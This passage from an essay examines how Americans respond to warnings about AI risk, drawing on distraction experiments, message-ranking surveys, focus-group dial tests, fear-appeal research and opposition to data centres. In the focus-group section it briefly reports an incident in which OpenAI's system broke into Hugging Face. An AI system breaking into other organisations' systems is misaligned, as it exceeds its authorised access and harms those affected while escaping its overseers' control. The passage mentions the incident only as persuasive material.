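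Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average difference between people who saw the existential headlines and the control group. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran.

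| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
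| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Ratings of immediate harms, which should fall if extinction headlines distract people, rose slightly in six of the seven comparisons with the control group, though only one of these increases was clearly more than chance. The exception was the rated impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. The two results on impact average to a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these data. In every group, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to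 do so.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. Her participants rated each danger separately, so they could give high scores to all of them. But a senator with one free hearing slot, an editor with one AI reporter, and a foundation with a fixed budget all have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but regards the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. The pandemic research gives a reason to take that question seriously, since it found that attention was limited.

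It is unclear whether the warnings of 2023 drew governments and donors away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as catastrophic misuse. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that included present harms. The same week, Britain held an international summit that concentrated on the most extreme dangers. In 2025 California passed SB 53, whose whistleblower protections cover reports of catastrophic risks but not reports of biased hiring software. That autumn the governor also signed a law on chatbots that befriend children. Nobody knows how much more governments and donors would have done about present harms if Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton had never mentioned extinction.

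*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that ChatGPT caused both the growth in AI investment and the alarm about extinction. This is a simpler explanation than that of some critics, who blame the growth on talk of extinction. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the explanation fits the order of events.

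### Which dangers do people find most compelling?

Campaigners who want new laws also have to decide what to talk about first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important.

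Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to care about a danger unconnected to their own experience.

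The results show which messages people preferred, but they don't show that messages about extinction have no effect. A less popular message may still persuade people. Three messages per subject is also a small sample. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, was enough to pull mental health well below average. Nobody in the survey had to sign a petition or call a politician. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning message may therefore produce more worry than pressure on lawmakers.

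The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Blue State, like Seismic, has an interest in finding that the usual message is failing. But campaigners who fear extinction would probably have preferred a different result.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that people take catastrophe more seriously after hearing about a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI danger as they listened. In late July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the appeal to the three executives with an account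 of how OpenAI's system had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect", after which warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

This fits the idea that people discount a warning from someone who may profit from it, but the two scripts also differed in other ways. The August version admitted that AI danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious did not report the number of participants or name a sponsor. Whoever paid evidently wanted stricter rules, since the researchers called the optimistic script the "opposition". Such a sponsor could use the finding that participants in the first round supported six policies, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared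 catastrophe.

The events of September 2026 have probably made some of these results out of date. The Hugging Face story shocked people in August partly because it was news to them, and far more Americans must have heard of it by October. Conservatives have since heard President Trump call AI dangers a hoax, so the same script might do worse with them now. But the executives quoted in it have also since asked for limits on their own products, which could make them more convincing than they were in July. The high ranking of jobs is more likely to have lasted, because job loss was already people's main worry in several earlier surveys, and candidates were still advertising about jobs and data centres in October, after weeks of headlines about extinction.

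### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that describes a serious threat and usually recommends a way to reduce it, such as a poster that shows a diseased lung and gives the number of a helpline. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes a standard theory in health communication, in which people who feel threatened ask themselves whether the recommended action would work and whether they could manage it. If they think both are true, they tend to deal with the danger. Otherwise, they tend to deal with their fear instead, by deciding that the message is exaggerated or by avoiding the subject, as a smoker who thinks he can't quit might stop looking at the poster.

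Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of half a century of experiments. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the people in the comparison groups, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Messages that described an effective response had a larger effect, but those that didn't still had one. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which such messages backfired. The review covered 248 separate samples and over 27,000 people, so it is a strong reason to doubt Trippenbach and colleagues' suspicion that talk of extinction simply drives people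 away.

Changing behaviour is harder than changing attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to vaccination.

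Warnings about AI have an extra difficulty, because individuals cannot protect themselves against a loss of control as they can against a disease by taking a vaccine. Someone frightened by Coxon could write to her senator, but to think this worthwhile, she would have to believe that the senator might listen, that Congress might pass a law, and that the law would restrain both American companies and their foreign competitors. Participants in the Engagious groups had doubts like these. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Evidence that a particular rule could work might have influenced some of these people, who did not need a more frightening description of the danger.

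Johanna's experiment supports this. Fear raised support for regulation, but believing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk* draws a similar lesson from earlier regulation, where people kept their confidence in oversight without understanding the technical details, as long as they could see the harm and trust the rules. If this applies to AI, a warning that offers no remedy will probably make people more worried and more willing to tell a pollster they want a pause, but few will do anything else.

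### What people actually do

Many people who worry about AI keep using it. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users described themselves as worried, almost the same share as among all adults. A student who gives up ChatGPT makes her work harder and has no measurable effect on the chance of human extinction. Her continued use is poor evidence that her fear is fake, just as driving to work is poor evidence that someone doesn't care about the climate. Refusing to do something easy that might help, such as signing a petition, would be stronger evidence.

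People may also see AI as a danger to society without feeling much personal urgency. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6 percent thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 percent thought it was that risky for the average American.

Americans have taken much more action against data centres. Opponents have blocked or delayed dozens of projects and won almost every ballot measure on data centres in November. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. Quinnipiac found 65 percent opposed at about the same time, and Annenberg's neutral option may explain much of the gap. Even in Annenberg's survey, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than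 two to one.

The research on fear appeals helps explain why. The threat is a higher electricity bill, and people can stop the project through a vote or a county meeting. Warnings about extinction are probably not the main cause, because much of the opposition came before the alarm of September. Most opponents in the Quinnipiac poll cited electricity costs and water use. The reported reasons did not include fear of AI itself, so the poll can't show how many opponents also had that fear. Researchers could test whether feelings about AI matter by asking some people about an AI data centre and others about a factory that would use as much power and water and make as much noise. If people object more to the data centre, those feelings are probably part of the reason.

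Job fears are harder to separate from warnings. In the Annenberg survey, 41 percent of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, including 50 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans. Some may have seen a colleague lose her job to software, while others may only have read an executive's forecast of such losses. Such a forecast is itself a warning, so at least part of the worry about jobs may come from warnings, though not from warnings about extinction. Quinnipiac's measure of expected job losses had already risen sharply by March 2026, so Coxon can't have caused that rise.

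The November elections are weak evidence of whether people would vote to prevent extinction. The ballot measures were about buildings, and in the best-known contest over AI rules, a primary, the winner had promised much the same rules as the loser. Jain's headline was that voters who thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top issues "don't care". Some may not care, but others may have thought that no candidate could do anything about the risk, which would be a good reason to vote on other issues, such as food prices.

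Protest is the clearest case of action that follows from the warnings themselves. In March 2026, demonstrators marched on Anthropic's office and asked every AI company to pause if the others did, a demand that would not lower anyone's existing electricity bill. Few people join such marches, and experiments that measure average opinion would miss them. If a warning reached 50 million people and one in 10,000 joined a campaign, it would gain 5,000 members, but a poll of 1,400 adults would probably not include any of them.
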